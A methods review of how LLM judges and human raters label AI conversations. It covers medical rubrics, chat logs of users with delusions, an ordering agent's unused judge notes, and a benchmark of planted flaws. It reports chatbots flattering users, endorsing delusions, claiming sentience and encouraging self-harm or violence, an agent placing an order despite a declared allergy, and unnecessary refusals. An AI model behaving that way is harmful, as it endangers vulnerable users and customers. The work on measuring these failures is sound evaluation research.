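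A list of criteria can also have flaws that checking the grader's accuracy wouldn't reveal. Dixit and Hosseini studied criteria in HealthBench Professional that require "at least one of the following". If a 6-point criterion lists three pieces of advice, a reply that gives one of them gets all 6 points. If the criterion is split into three worth 2 points each, the same reply gets 2. The researchers split every combined criterion, including those that require all the items, and regraded the same replies from six models. Scores fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, but the ranking of the models didn't change. The result shows that part of the score depends on how the criteria are divided, but not which version is right, since the physicians may well have meant that one piece of advice was enough.

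Dixit and Hosseini also asked five language models to find criteria that were too rigid, too vague or otherwise flawed. The models agreed closely on whether replies met the criteria, with kappas from 0.74 to 0.88, but much less on which criteria were flawed, with average kappas between 0.08 and 0.30. Checking a reply against a criterion is a narrower task than deciding whether the criterion is good, which requires judgement about medicine and what the user needs. Models can do much of the checking, but there is little evidence that they can review the criteria.

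### How one team divided the work

Few teams have 262 physicians, and *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a small one. One of the researchers spent 12 weeks at an American university with three developers who were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The experts were the university's teaching consultants.

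The developers first wrote criteria based on advice they found online, but these criteria were too generic. They then ran three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, who revised the criteria and compared a language model's ratings of the chatbot with their own. Where the ratings differed, the experts clarified the wording or the scale. They couldn't see how a change affected the model's ratings, so they made only small edits. Several also found the task confusing because they kept thinking about what they wanted from the chatbot instead of how to improve the criteria.

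Next, the team asked experts to rate the chatbot's conversations. This soon proved too tedious, since they had to read each conversation, decide which criteria applied, and give a rating and a reason. The developers took over the rating, believing the workshops had taught them how an expert would judge. They also used the language model as a judge to compare their chatbot with a standard GPT model, and adjusted the judge's prompt until its results came closer to the experts' and their own. As with AutoMISC, the judge's agreement with the ratings used to tune it probably overstates how well it works.

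The team also questioned criteria on which almost every reply got a perfect score, because these didn't help to tell the two chatbots apart. That is reasonable when comparing chatbots, but such criteria are still useful for checking safety. If every chatbot currently avoids recommending aspirin for children, a criterion that tests for this won't affect their ranking, but it is the only one that would catch a later version that does recommend it.

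The experts thus had the most influence over the criteria and the least over the ratings. This saves time, but reading conversations is also how experts would discover missing criteria. One consultant suggested editing the criteria live, so the experts could watch the ratings change and see where the model misapplied the criteria. Szymanski and colleagues recommend regular expert reviews throughout a project. They observed only one team, before its chatbot was in use, so they couldn't see which problems the team's criteria would have missed.

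## Chat logs of users with delusions: 28 codes across 391,562 messages

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) collected the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking in conversations with chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. They read conversations from the logs to develop a codebook of 28 codes, then had a language model apply it to all 391,562 messages.

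A delusion is a belief that a person keeps despite clear evidence against it. One participant believed they had invented a way to travel faster than light, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. Another first used the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

Many participants came from a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions, so the study can describe conversations involving delusions but can't show how common they are or how they differ from ordinary ones. The logs range from 125 messages to 121,415, and two people account for almost half the total, so a plain count mostly reflects a few people. The chatbots expressed romantic interest in about a fifth of all their messages, but the average is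 9% when each participant is weighted equally.

### From 53 draft codes to 28

Five of the researchers each began by reading in full the three logs they had at the time. They noted recurring themes and, with guidance from a psychiatrist on the team, added others from clinical questionnaires and diagnostic manuals. This gave them 53 draft codes. They favoured codes that were common in the logs or pointed to possible harm, and ended up with 28, of which 18 apply to chatbot messages and 10 to user messages.

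The researchers revised the codebook in three rounds. In each round, they coded a sample of messages by hand, had a model code the same messages, read the ones on which they and the model disagreed, and changed the definitions to resolve the disagreements. Some of the final rules seem intended to prevent particular mistakes. For example, the code for metaphysical themes covers talk of "recursion" and "emergence" but excludes messages about a programmer stuck on recursion or a butterfly emerging from a cocoon. Nearly every code also specifies who is speaking to whom. A love poem from the chatbot to the user counts, but not one that the chatbot drafts for the user to send to someone else.

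A model is useful at this stage because it relies only on the written definition, while researchers who have discussed a code for weeks may fill gaps in the definition without noticing. The risk is that researchers settle a disagreement by redefining the code as something the model can detect. Many of the final definitions require an explicit statement, with the word in capitals. A user counts as isolated only if they say they feel alone or cut off, so someone who mentions speaking only to the chatbot for a week may not count. This probably makes the code more reliable, but it also narrows what the code measures.

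Some codes overlap by definition. If a chatbot writes "I love you", the message counts as both romantic interest and a claim to be sentient, because the sentience code includes any emotion the chatbot attributes to itself.

### A score and a cut-off

The model, a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, received one code at a time, along with the code's definition and examples, the message to be coded, and the three messages before it. It returned a short reason, supporting quotations from the message, and a score from 0 to 10. Each chatbot message was scored on 18 codes and each user message on 10, which makes about 5.6 million scores.

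A cut-off turns each score into a yes or a no. Moore and colleagues used a cut-off of 7 for most codes. For codes about self-harm and violence, and a few others, they used 9. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a model scores 1,000 messages, 20 of which really show the feature:

| Cut-off | Messages marked | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | 19 | 0.43 | 0.95 |
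| 7 | 24 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 12 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Raising the cut-off can never improve recall, because it only removes messages from the marked set. It improves precision if higher scores are more often right. The researchers assumed this, treating the score as a rough measure of the model's confidence. But they had asked the model to score how strongly the message shows the feature, not how confident it was. A calm, brief mention of suicidal thoughts can be unmistakable without being strong, and a cut-off of 9 could exclude it.

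A high cut-off suits a researcher who wants few false examples of chatbots encouraging violence, but it would suit an alarm for finding users in danger poorly, because missing a case is worse than a false alert. The model also scored each message only once, at a setting that lets its answers vary, so some messages near a cut-off would probably fall on the other side of it in a second run, though the paper doesn't report how many.

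In a later study, *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested how 18 configurations of newer and older models would continue excerpts from these logs. They reused the codes and the prompt, with GPT-5.1 as the judge, but lowered the cut-off from 9 to 5 for the four harm codes they kept. With the lower cut-off, fainter attempts to discourage self-harm count in a chatbot's favour, and fainter encouragement counts against it. The harm rates in the two papers are therefore on different scales and hard to compare.

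Which of the two judges did better also depends on the measure. On messages that people had coded, Gemini had the higher kappa (0.56 against 0.51), while GPT-5.1 had the higher accuracy (79.8% against 77.9%).

### What a check on 560 messages can show

To check the model's labels, Moore and colleagues took ten messages that the model had marked with each code and ten at random. Three people coded each message without seeing the model's label, and the majority decided. The seven raters were all co-authors of the paper. They shared expertise in the codebook rather than clinical training.

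The model agreed with the majority on 77.9% of the 560 messages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.566. Fleiss' kappa among the raters was 0.613, and the researchers describe the two as comparable. The results look different when one separates the two halves of the sample:

| | Random half | Flagged half | All 560 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the human majority | 25 | 166 | 191 |
| Marked by the model | 49 | 250 | 299 |
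| Marked by both | 19 | 164 | 183 |
| Recall | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Precision | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Kappa, model and majority | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Kappa, among the raters | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The overall recall of 0.96 is high mainly because of how the researchers chose the sample. The model is unlikely to have missed a message that it had already flagged. Only the random half of the sample is a proper test for misses, and there the model missed 6 of 25 positives. With so few positives, the true recall could be from about 0.57 to 0.89.

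Even that figure pools all the codes, so it gives almost no information about the rare ones. The appendix lists a recall of 1.00 for suicidal thoughts, based on eight positives. The final count was 69 suicidal messages out of roughly 181,000 user messages. If the model had missed another 69, the chance of finding even one of them among ten random user messages would be less than half a percent, so the check would almost certainly still have produced a recall of 1.00.

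The kappas are higher for the whole sample than for either half because the halves differ so much in their share of positive messages. By the human majority, 59% of messages are positive in the flagged half and 9% in the random half, so pooling them raises kappa for any rater or model that can broadly tell the halves apart. Within each half, the model is further behind the raters than the overall figures suggest, with a kappa of 0.45 against their 0.56 in the flagged half and 0.26 against 0.44 in the random half. Even these figures understate the gap, because the model was compared with a majority vote.

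In the random half, the model marked almost twice as many messages as the human annotators did, so its totals for the whole collection are probably too high for many codes. Correcting them would take a much larger random sample.

Agreement also varied widely from code to code. In this table, "upheld" means that the human majority agreed with the model's yes:

| Code | Messages marked in all logs | Upheld in the check | Kappa, model and majority | Kappa, among raters |
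|---|---|---|---|---|
| User expresses isolation | 3,534 | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 45,086 | 11 of 12 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 50,613 | 13 of 14 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 59,822 | 9 of 12 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Chatbot facilitates violence | 179 | 3 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 83,342 | 5 of 14 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
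| Chatbot ascribes grand significance | 75,450 | 4 of 13 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Chatbot expresses friendship | 21,580 | 1 of 6 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Chatbot dismisses counterevidence | 6,145 | none marked | undefined | −0.07 |

With only twenty messages per code, the precision estimates are rough. If people uphold three flags out of ten, the true precision could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. The results still help to separate the model's errors from problems with the codes. The raters agreed closely about which messages facilitated violence, so a vague definition can't explain the model's errors on that code. They barely agreed on grand significance and friendship, so those codes need revision before anyone can say how well the model applies them.

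Thirty of the 280 messages that the model had supposedly flagged fell below the final cut-offs, probably because the researchers drew the sample with looser cut-offs or from an earlier run. These included all ten for dismissing counterevidence (the bottom row). The model and the human majority agreed that none of the 20 messages sampled for that code showed it, so the 100% accuracy provides no evidence about whether the model was right to mark 6,145 messages in the full logs.

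These differences affect how reliable the study's main totals are. Chatbots showed sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement, in more than 70% of their messages. That count is probably about right, because most of it comes from positive affirmation, a code that people upheld in 15 of 18 cases. But this code includes remarks like "Great idea", which are also common in ordinary chats. The more alarming claim, that chatbots ascribed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of messages, depends on a code that people upheld in 4 of 13 cases.

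Findings about "all participants" can also be produced by a low rate of false positives. The model marked at least one user message in every log as expressing romantic interest, and five or more in 15 of the 19 logs. A model that wrongly flags one message in a thousand will flag about five in a log of 5,000 user messages, even if none of them express romantic interest.

The human labels also contain mistakes. When the researchers reviewed some of the disagreements, they sometimes sided with the model. In one message, a chatbot wrote that it could feel the user's feet on the ground. Two of three raters had said this didn't misrepresent its abilities, but the researchers later thought it probably did.

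### Two codes that people checked in full

For the two most sensitive user codes, two researchers read every message the model had marked and discussed any disagreements. They confirmed that 69 of 81 messages (85%) expressed suicidal thoughts and that 82 of 133 (62%) expressed violent thoughts towards others. Both codes had scored 8 out of 10 in the 20-message check, so that small sample did not show that the code for violent thoughts was much less reliable.

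The full review removed false alarms but couldn't find messages the model had missed, because nobody read the unmarked ones. The counts of 69 and 82 are therefore closer to minimums than totals. The two reviewers also knew that the model had marked every message they read, which may have inclined them to accept doubtful cases.

Moore and colleagues then looked at what chatbots wrote within the next three messages. After a suicidal message, chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%, about 7 of the 69. After a violent message, they discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%, about 28 of the 82.

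These are the most serious findings in the paper, but people confirmed only the users' messages. The labels for the chatbot's responses came from the model and have not had a full human check. In the 20-message checks, people upheld 3 of 10 flags for facilitating violence, 3 of 10 for discouraging violence and 3 of 10 for facilitating self-harm. The model's flags may be more reliable directly after an explicit threat, since real encouragement is more likely there than elsewhere in the logs. At most 453 messages fall within these windows, so two people could read them all to find out.

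The cases also aren't independent. Only two participants had five or more confirmed violent messages, and only three had five or more suicidal ones. A rate of one in three may reflect a couple of long relationships with a chatbot as much as it reflects chatbots in general.

### What three earlier messages leave out

The median conversation in the logs has 14 messages, but the longest has 5,067. The model and the human raters coded each message with only the three preceding messages as context. Giving both the same excerpt makes the comparison fair, but if a message's meaning depends on something much earlier, both can make the same mistake, which then counts as agreement.

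Roleplay is the clearest case. A user and a chatbot might agree on a story early in a conversation, and 400 messages later the user tells a character, "I know you're real." Someone who has read the agreement may take this as a line of dialogue. For the participant who came to believe in a fictional character, the same line could have been fiction in the first month and a delusion later. Three messages are often too few to tell which it is, and even the whole log may not be enough, because the change can be gradual.

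The codebook also treats roleplay differently from code to code. It excludes fiction from delusions and violence, but counts romantic roleplay between user and chatbot as romantic interest. One of its examples of a chatbot misrepresenting its abilities is a line of erotic roleplay describing physical contact. A log full of roleplay can therefore score high on romance and misrepresented abilities even if the user always knows it is fiction. Moore and colleagues say they needed many revisions to get the model to separate roleplay from sincere statements, and that it still makes mistakes.

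Euphemism mostly causes the opposite error. The code for suicidal thoughts requires explicit present or future intent. "I'll be with her soon" is harmless if "she" is away on a trip and alarming if she has died, and the message that makes this clear may be hundreds of messages earlier. A model that follows the definition should give the sentence a low score, and people who see the same excerpt should agree with that score.

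More context might not improve the labels, because a judge that has read 300 messages about cosmic destiny might label an ordinary reply as delusional. In *DelusionEval*, the judge received all the preceding messages in each excerpt, usually up to 20, but the paper doesn't compare the judge's labels with labels made from less context.

They did test the chatbots with a longer history. When they put another 350 messages before the excerpts, the share of replies in which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This is good reason to test chatbots on long conversations. But according to the paper's description, the judge also reads the preceding messages, so part of the rise could come from a change in its labelling. Having the judge score the same replies with and without the extra history would separate changes in its labelling from changes in the chatbot's replies.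 A similar test for the original study would be to show raters the full conversation behind some of the 560 messages and count how many labels they change.

### Findings that needed every message

The researchers needed a model to label every message so that they could study the order in which themes appeared. Careful readers could have found most of the themes in these logs without one.

Some codes are associated with longer conversations. For each code, Moore and colleagues used its presence or absence in a message to predict the logarithm of the number of messages remaining, controlling for how far through the conversation the message was. After a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer.

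It is tempting to read this as romance keeping people talking, but the calculation can't distinguish that from the reverse. If a message is a fraction $f$ of the way through a conversation of $L$ messages, the number remaining is $(1-f)L$, and

$$\log(\text{remaining}) = \log L + \log(1-f).$$

Messages at the same relative position can differ only in $L$, the length of the whole conversation, so the result means that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. Moore and colleagues allow that romantic messages may prolong a conversation, or may appear because it has already gone on for a long time.

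Label errors could push this result in either direction, but errors unrelated to length shrink it. If a share $q$ of the marked messages and a share $m$ of the unmarked ones really have the feature, the observed difference in log length is about $(q-m)$ times the true difference. For chatbots' romantic interest, $q$ was 11/12 in the check and there were no misses, so a true doubling of length would appear as a factor of about 1.9. For misrepresented abilities, $q$ was 5/14, so a true doubling would appear as a factor of only about 1.3.

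Yet misrepresented abilities are among the seven codes most strongly linked to conversation length. Either the true link is very strong, or the model's false alarms are more common in long conversations, perhaps because those contain more roleplay. We can't distinguish these explanations with a check that doesn't separate long conversations from short ones.

The codebook may also partly explain another finding. The paper reports that after a user expresses romantic interest, the chatbot is 7.4 times more likely to express it within three messages and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. A chatbot that answers "I love you too" adds to both figures, because the phrase falls under both codes. The second figure would be more informative if it excluded declarations of love.

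Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the labels to ask whether users or chatbots keep delusions going. They treated each delusional message as a push that makes later delusional messages more likely and then fades:

$$z_t = e^{-\lambda}(z_{t-1} + u_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the influence that has built up by turn $t$, $u_t$ is the number of new delusional messages, and $\lambda$ sets how fast their effect fades. The researchers estimated the strength and the rate of fading separately for four routes:

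| Influence | Strength | Turns until half has faded |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.5 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.4 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect soon disappeared. A chatbot's own delusional messages had a weaker but lasting effect on what it wrote next, and over whole conversations this influence contributed most. A model that left out the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the data clearly worse. Mehta and colleagues note that these patterns over time are consistent with cause and effect but don't prove it.

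The reported precision and recall are 0.75 and 0.82 for the chatbot labels, and 0.67 and 0.80 for the user labels. These figures exactly match the results of the 20-message checks, so they almost certainly come from the same samples, half of which the model had flagged. The recall figures are therefore too high. In each check, the model left eight messages unmarked, and people found a delusion in two of them. If that rate held for all the unmarked messages in the logs, recall would be about 0.55 for chatbots and 0.33 for users. Two misses out of eight are far too few to establish these lower figures, but they also leave little support for a recall of 0.80.

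Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes the labels have no errors. Random errors would mostly make the four routes harder to tell apart. A bigger concern is that errors in neighbouring messages may be related, because the judge is given the previous three messages along with each one it labels. If a user writes something plainly delusional and the chatbot gives a vague reply, the user's words may lead the judge to mark the reply too. Sometimes that is correct, since a reply like "Exactly!" is an endorsement only in context. But if the judge does this too readily, the labels will show users having a strong, brief effect on chatbots, which is what the study found.

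The chatbots' influence on themselves is less exposed to this problem. In an alternating conversation, the three messages before a chatbot's reply include only one of its own, and this influence takes 2.5 of the chatbot's turns to fade by half. Relabelling some conversations without context and refitting the model would show how much of each effect depends on the judge having read the preceding messages.

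## A food-ordering agent: defects that show only across turns

Earlier messages also matter in everyday transactions. When a customer orders coffee through a chatbot, "Order placed!" is a good reply only if the cart is right and the customer has agreed to buy what is in it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) tested an ordering agent at their own company, Lumivate. They report that its built-in LLM judge caught few of the faults that reviewers found by reading whole conversations. But their main figures mostly describe a release check that never used the judge's output, so those figures are much weaker evidence about what the judge noticed.

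### The agent, the judge and the gate

The agent takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. It searches the menu, adds and changes cart items, answers product questions and applies dietary restrictions. It should place an order only after the customer explicitly confirms it. Zhang and colleagues describe the agent as deployed, but the customers in the study were simulated. A program picked a language and a scenario, such as a large group order or a cancellation, and ran a conversation with five to nine customer turns.

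A language model then judged the transcript on intent, brand voice and personalization (roughly, whether the agent understood the request, sounded like the brand and used what it knew about the customer). It gave a pass or a fail on each, with a reason, and could add a note about a suspected bug. If the transcript failed on any of the three, the system saved the case in a ledger, which it later used to build automated tests.

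A separate gate determined whether the conversation passed overall. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded rule. The judge's scores and notes did not affect the result.

### An allergy declared at the last moment

In one scenario, the customer asks what is in the cart and then writes, "actually I just realised I'm allergic to dairy — go ahead and confirm anyway." A safe agent would check the cart for dairy and mention any it found before placing the order. Zhang and colleagues quote only the customer's lines, but if the cart held a flat white, an unsafe agent might answer, "Done! Your order will be ready in ten minutes."

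| What a rater sees | What the rater can conclude |
|---|---|
| The agent's last reply | The reply is friendly and clear |
| Also the customer's last message | The agent ignored an allergy, but the order may contain no dairy |
| Also the agent's earlier list of the cart | The order includes a flat white, which is normally made with milk |
| Also the turn in which the customer ordered it | Whether the customer asked for oat milk |
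| Also the record of the cart and the order | Whether the list was right and the agent really placed the order |

The word "anyway" makes the case harder, because the customer may be accepting the risk or may have forgotten that a flat white contains milk. An agent could find out by naming the drink and asking again, and a codebook could require this.

The judge classified this scenario under brand voice, and the gate passed it. In another scenario, the customer asks the price of a flat white, then how much caffeine it has and whether it is stronger than a latte, and finally says to confirm the order. The confirmation refers to an offer made three turns earlier, so a rater has to check that offer to see whether the agent has changed the item or the price.

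Similar faults occur with real customers. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, describes a conversation in which the customer said the agent was looking at the wrong order. The agent kept using that order, the customer confirmed it on the screen, and the conversation ended in a transfer to a person before anyone had checked the right order. A rater who read only the confirmation would see a customer agreeing with the agent.

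Zhang and colleagues argue that their judge misses such faults because it scores only the last reply. But elsewhere they write that it scores the transcript, and many of its notes describe cart and confirmation faults that would be hard to find from the last reply alone. They also rate how often the judge catches different defects, from "medium" for an invented statistic to almost never for a confirmation of an outdated offer, but give no counts for these ratings. A judge may plausibly do worse when it has to compare more turns, but this study doesn't measure that.

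### Two of nine, and none of 23

Reviewers read the full conversations and the agent's tool calls (its requests to the menu, cart and ordering software). They counted a fault as recurring only if it appeared in several conversations, kinds of scenario or languages.

| Conversations | What the researchers counted | Caught automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers 166 to 196 | 9 recurring problems | 2 |
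| Numbers 166 to 265 | 23 confirmed defects | 0 |
| Numbers 166 to 265 | 100 conversations | 0 failed by the gate |

The rows have different denominators, so their percentages can't be averaged. One recurring problem may include many defects, and one conversation may contain several defects or none. The first figure is also very imprecise, since 2 of 9 is compatible with a true rate from 6% to 55%. The "one in five" in the title combines this result with a running estimate of about 18% across batches, for which Zhang and colleagues give no counts.

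The figures of 2 and 0 also seem to describe different parts of the system. The first batch is part of the second, as the conversation numbers show. The gate failed none of the 100 conversations in the larger batch, so it can't have failed any in the smaller one. Something else must have caught the two problems credited to it, probably the judge's ledger.

It is unclear whether the judge recorded all 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues write that human review confirmed them "in the ledger", and later describe the ledger as the judge's own output. If both descriptions are right, the judge recorded all 23, and the zero means only that the gate ignored them. If the reviewers kept a separate list, the judge may have missed some. Either way, 0 of 23 is not the judge's recall.

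### Failing to notice, to classify and to act

The researchers also examined the judge's comments on 220 conversations, which change how to interpret the earlier figures. The judge added a bug note to 125 conversations (57%). Of these notes, 114 described faults with the confirmation step or the cart, and the judge filed 113 of those under brand voice. The gate failed none of the 220 conversations.

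A fault can go unreported because the judge doesn't notice it, the rubric has no suitable category for it, or nothing acts on what the judge writes. Zhang and colleagues established the last of these conclusively by checking the code. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, each time because the agent hadn't replied. In another 144, the agent replied and the judge wrote a note about quality, and all of them passed. These counts don't measure the judge's ability, because even a perfect judge would have produced the same result if nothing acted on its notes. The researchers also point out that no statistical correction can recover the true number of faults from a gate that reports none.

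The failure to classify is also well supported. Over three batches, the reviewers found 30 recurring problems:

| Kind of problem | Recurring problems | Axis in the judge's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of the cart, quantities and references | 8 | none |
| Product knowledge and use of tools | 8 | partly covered by intent |
| Brand voice | 7 | brand voice |
| Guardrails, such as the confirmation step | 3 | none |
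| Recovery, for example after a customer withdraws a complaint | 2 | none |
| Safety, such as allergies | 2 | none |

Half of the problems had no category. A developer who saw a high failure rate for brand voice might rewrite the agent's tone and leave the confirmation step broken.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the judge's notes with a keyword search, which may have misplaced some. Almost every completed order involves a confirmation, so the search might count a complaint about the wording of a confirmation message as a confirmation fault when it belongs under brand voice. The search found only one note about tone, which seems low. But the judge filed 121 of the 125 notes under brand voice, including both notes about product knowledge. However the notes are sorted, that category gives almost no information about what went wrong.

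Other judges have better rubrics. The judge prompt in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) has separate scores for following the required steps and for respecting guardrails. It also has the judge check whether the agent claimed to have done something without a matching successful tool call. With such a rubric, a judge that detected the ordering agent's skipped confirmation step would at least have had a score in which to record it.

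The evidence that the judge notices defects is the weakest. Zhang and colleagues write that it makes the right observation in most defective conversations, but they never compare its notes with human labels, so many of the notes may be false alarms. In a separate check, two people labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with a kappa of 0.61, and 16 conversations (20%) were marked by at least one of them. If that rate held for the 220 conversations, about 44 would be defective, and at least 81 of the judge's 125 notes would concern conversations in which neither person would have seen a defect.

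The researchers believe the two annotators missed some defects, and they are probably right, so this estimate may underrate the judge. Comparing the judge's labels directly with the annotators' would be better and should be easy. The researchers already have both sets, because they removed the judge's notes from the 80 conversations before showing them to the annotators.

Connecting the gate directly to the notes would be risky until someone makes that comparison. The gate would have failed 57% of the conversations, perhaps most of them wrongly, and developers tend to ignore warnings that appear that often.

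### Whether more information would help

Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories, allowing a fault in any of them to fail a conversation, and showing the judge how the cart and other records change from turn to turn. They predict that adding the categories alone would improve the labels but reveal few additional cross-turn faults. They haven't tested any of these changes.

Tests by Khoury, Lin and Mishra (2026), in *SAGE*, suggest that showing a judge the record doesn't always help. They planted faults in existing booking and customer-service dialogues and gave some judges the recorded details from before and after each turn. In one test, where the system had recorded details that the customer never gave, GPT-4.1's F1 was 0.92 from the transcript alone and 0.83 with the record. On another dataset, the record raised the F1 of the smaller GPT-4.1-mini by 0.07. Khoury and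 colleagues warn that the effect depends on the prompt.

They also found that people can overlook faults in a record. Two annotators who saw the dialogue and the recorded details agreed at a kappa of 0.94. They marked all 14 premature confirmations as failures, but only 1 of 30 cases in which the system had dropped a detail the customer supplied. They may have missed the omissions or thought them unimportant. The ordering agent's reviewers could have passed over cart faults in the same way, and high agreement between them wouldn't have revealed it.

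### Were the human reviewers human?

Zhang and colleagues describe their standard as exhaustive human review, but the review of the third batch may have been partly automated. In that batch of 160 conversations, one reviewer for each family of scenarios flagged suspected problems, 147 in all. A "skeptic verifier" that was "prompted to refute each finding" confirmed 85 and explicitly refuted 22.

The paper doesn't state whether these reviewers or the verifier were people or language models. "Prompted" is the usual word for instructing a model, and the researchers call the process "human-in-the-loop", which normally means people supervise automated work. If models did much of the reviewing and verifying, the study partly compares one set of models with another, and faults that all of them tend to miss would go unrecorded.

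This doesn't affect the figures of 2 of 9 and 0 of 23, which seem to come from one analyst reading the conversations. Relying on one analyst is a separate weakness, because the two annotators in the 80-conversation check found very different numbers of defects. But the finding that half of the 30 recurring problems had no category does depend partly on the third batch's reviewers, since 14 of the 30 came from that batch.

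The researchers also built the agent, chose the scenarios and analysed the results. They included many scenarios that tend to produce cross-turn faults, so such faults are probably less common in ordinary customers' conversations. The finding most likely to apply elsewhere, which doesn't depend on these counts, is that a company can run a judge on every conversation and still have a release check that doesn't use the judge's results.

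### RankJudge: one flaw in one turn

Nobody knows how many faults the ordering agent's conversations really contain. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, avoid this problem by planting the faults themselves. Each test item is a pair of conversations about the same document, such as a research paper or a company's annual report. One conversation has a single flaw in a single turn, and the other puts the assistant in a similar situation but has it respond well. GPT-5.5 produces each pair in three steps:

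1. It plans both conversations turn by turn, given one of seven types of flaw and one of seven styles of user, such as skeptical or vague.
2. It writes the conversations. The flawed turn has to match the others in tone and length.
3. In separate calls that include the intended answer, it checks that the plans make sense, that the flaw appears only where it should, and that the document supports everything else.

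The judge reads both conversations and has to identify the better one, the flawed turn in the other, and the type of flaw. It gets credit only if all three answers are right. The researchers can still distinguish a judge that notices a flaw but misclassifies it from one that doesn't notice it.

In one pair, the user asks whether certain settings in a machine-learning method are learned or picked. The assistant explains what the settings do but says it can't tell from the material whether they are learned, although the paper states that they aren't. The correct type is "unnecessary refusal". The weakest judge, gpt-oss-20b, chose the right conversation and turn but labeled the flaw "evasion", so it got no credit. That label is defensible, since the assistant did avoid the question.

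Anyone who has the document can see this flaw in a single turn. Only two of the seven flaw types, contradicting an earlier answer and forgetting an earlier instruction, require a judge to compare turns. They make up 167 of the 652 pairs in RankJudge's final test, so only about a quarter of the pairs test cross-turn judgement.

### How the judges did

Tang and colleagues tested 21 models in May 2026, before the release of the strongest models now available. They rated judges and pairs on a single Elo scale, a system best known from chess. A judge "wins" against a pair if it gets all three parts right, and the ratings give its chance of doing so:

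$$P(\text{all three right}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{pair}} - R_{\text{judge}})/400}}$$

The hardest flaw was failing to ask for clarification, with a median pair rating of 1525. Unnecessary refusals and made-up answers were the easiest, both at 849. Putting these ratings into the formula gives a rough idea of what the judges' scores mean:

| Judge | Rating | Chance on a median missed clarification | Chance on a median refusal or made-up answer |
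|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 92% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1867 | 88% | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 48% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 1% | 38% |

The other types, including both that require comparing turns, fall between these extremes. This suggests that cross-turn flaws are not always the hardest for an LLM judge to detect. If the judge has the whole conversation and a definition of the flaw, it can be harder to detect that the agent missed a vague question than to detect a contradiction.

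Weak judges also overused one category, much as the ordering agent's judge overused brand voice. They labelled up to 42 percentage points too many flaws as "evasion", although the correct category was always available. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed within 2 points of the true share for every type. Adding categories to the ordering agent's rubric might therefore help a strong judge much more than a weak one. Better instructions may not make a weaker judge as accurate as a stronger one. Four rewritten prompts, some with detailed rules for telling the flaws apart, failed to bring Claude Opus 4.7 up to the accuracy of the older Opus 4.6.

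GPT-5.5's second place may be inflated, because GPT-5.5 also wrote and checked the pairs. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a smaller set, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. A team building a similar test should therefore not rank the model that wrote it.

### What planted flaws leave out

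RankJudge's judges are told that one of the two conversations contains exactly one bad reply. A judge monitoring an ordering agent may be given a conversation with no flaw, and its false alarms matter as much as its misses. Tang and colleagues also had judges score 100 pairs one conversation at a time, warning them that a conversation might have no flaw. The strongest judge scored the good conversations more than 4 points higher than the flawed ones on a ten-point scale, while for the weakest three the difference was less than 1. The researchers report these differences but not how often a judge called a good conversation flawed, which someone setting up a gate would most need to know.

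A planted flaw also has no consequences. The generator writes the turns before and after it as if nothing had gone wrong. If an ordering agent adds the wrong drink, by contrast, the total is wrong too, and the customer may end up confirming an order they never meant to place. Reviewers then have to decide which turn was at fault and whether to count one defect or three. RankJudge's conversations also contain no cart and no tool calls, so a judge never has to check whether the assistant did what it claimed. (Some tests of ordering and booking agents check this by comparing the final database with the expected one.)

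The quality checks also remove many borderline flaws. GPT-5.5 generated 174 pairs with a badly organized answer, but 130 failed the check that both conversations had followed their plans, often because the supposedly muddled answer was clear enough. Only 30 reached the final test. The researchers also dropped the hardest 5% of remaining pairs, of all types, because these were the most likely to have wrong labels. Of these 34 pairs, 23 had a missed clarification. Dropping the hardest pairs is a sensible way to remove bad labels, but it probably also removes some real flaws that are hard to see. When the researchers checked 120 pairs by hand, they found 17 to be ambiguous or mislabelled.

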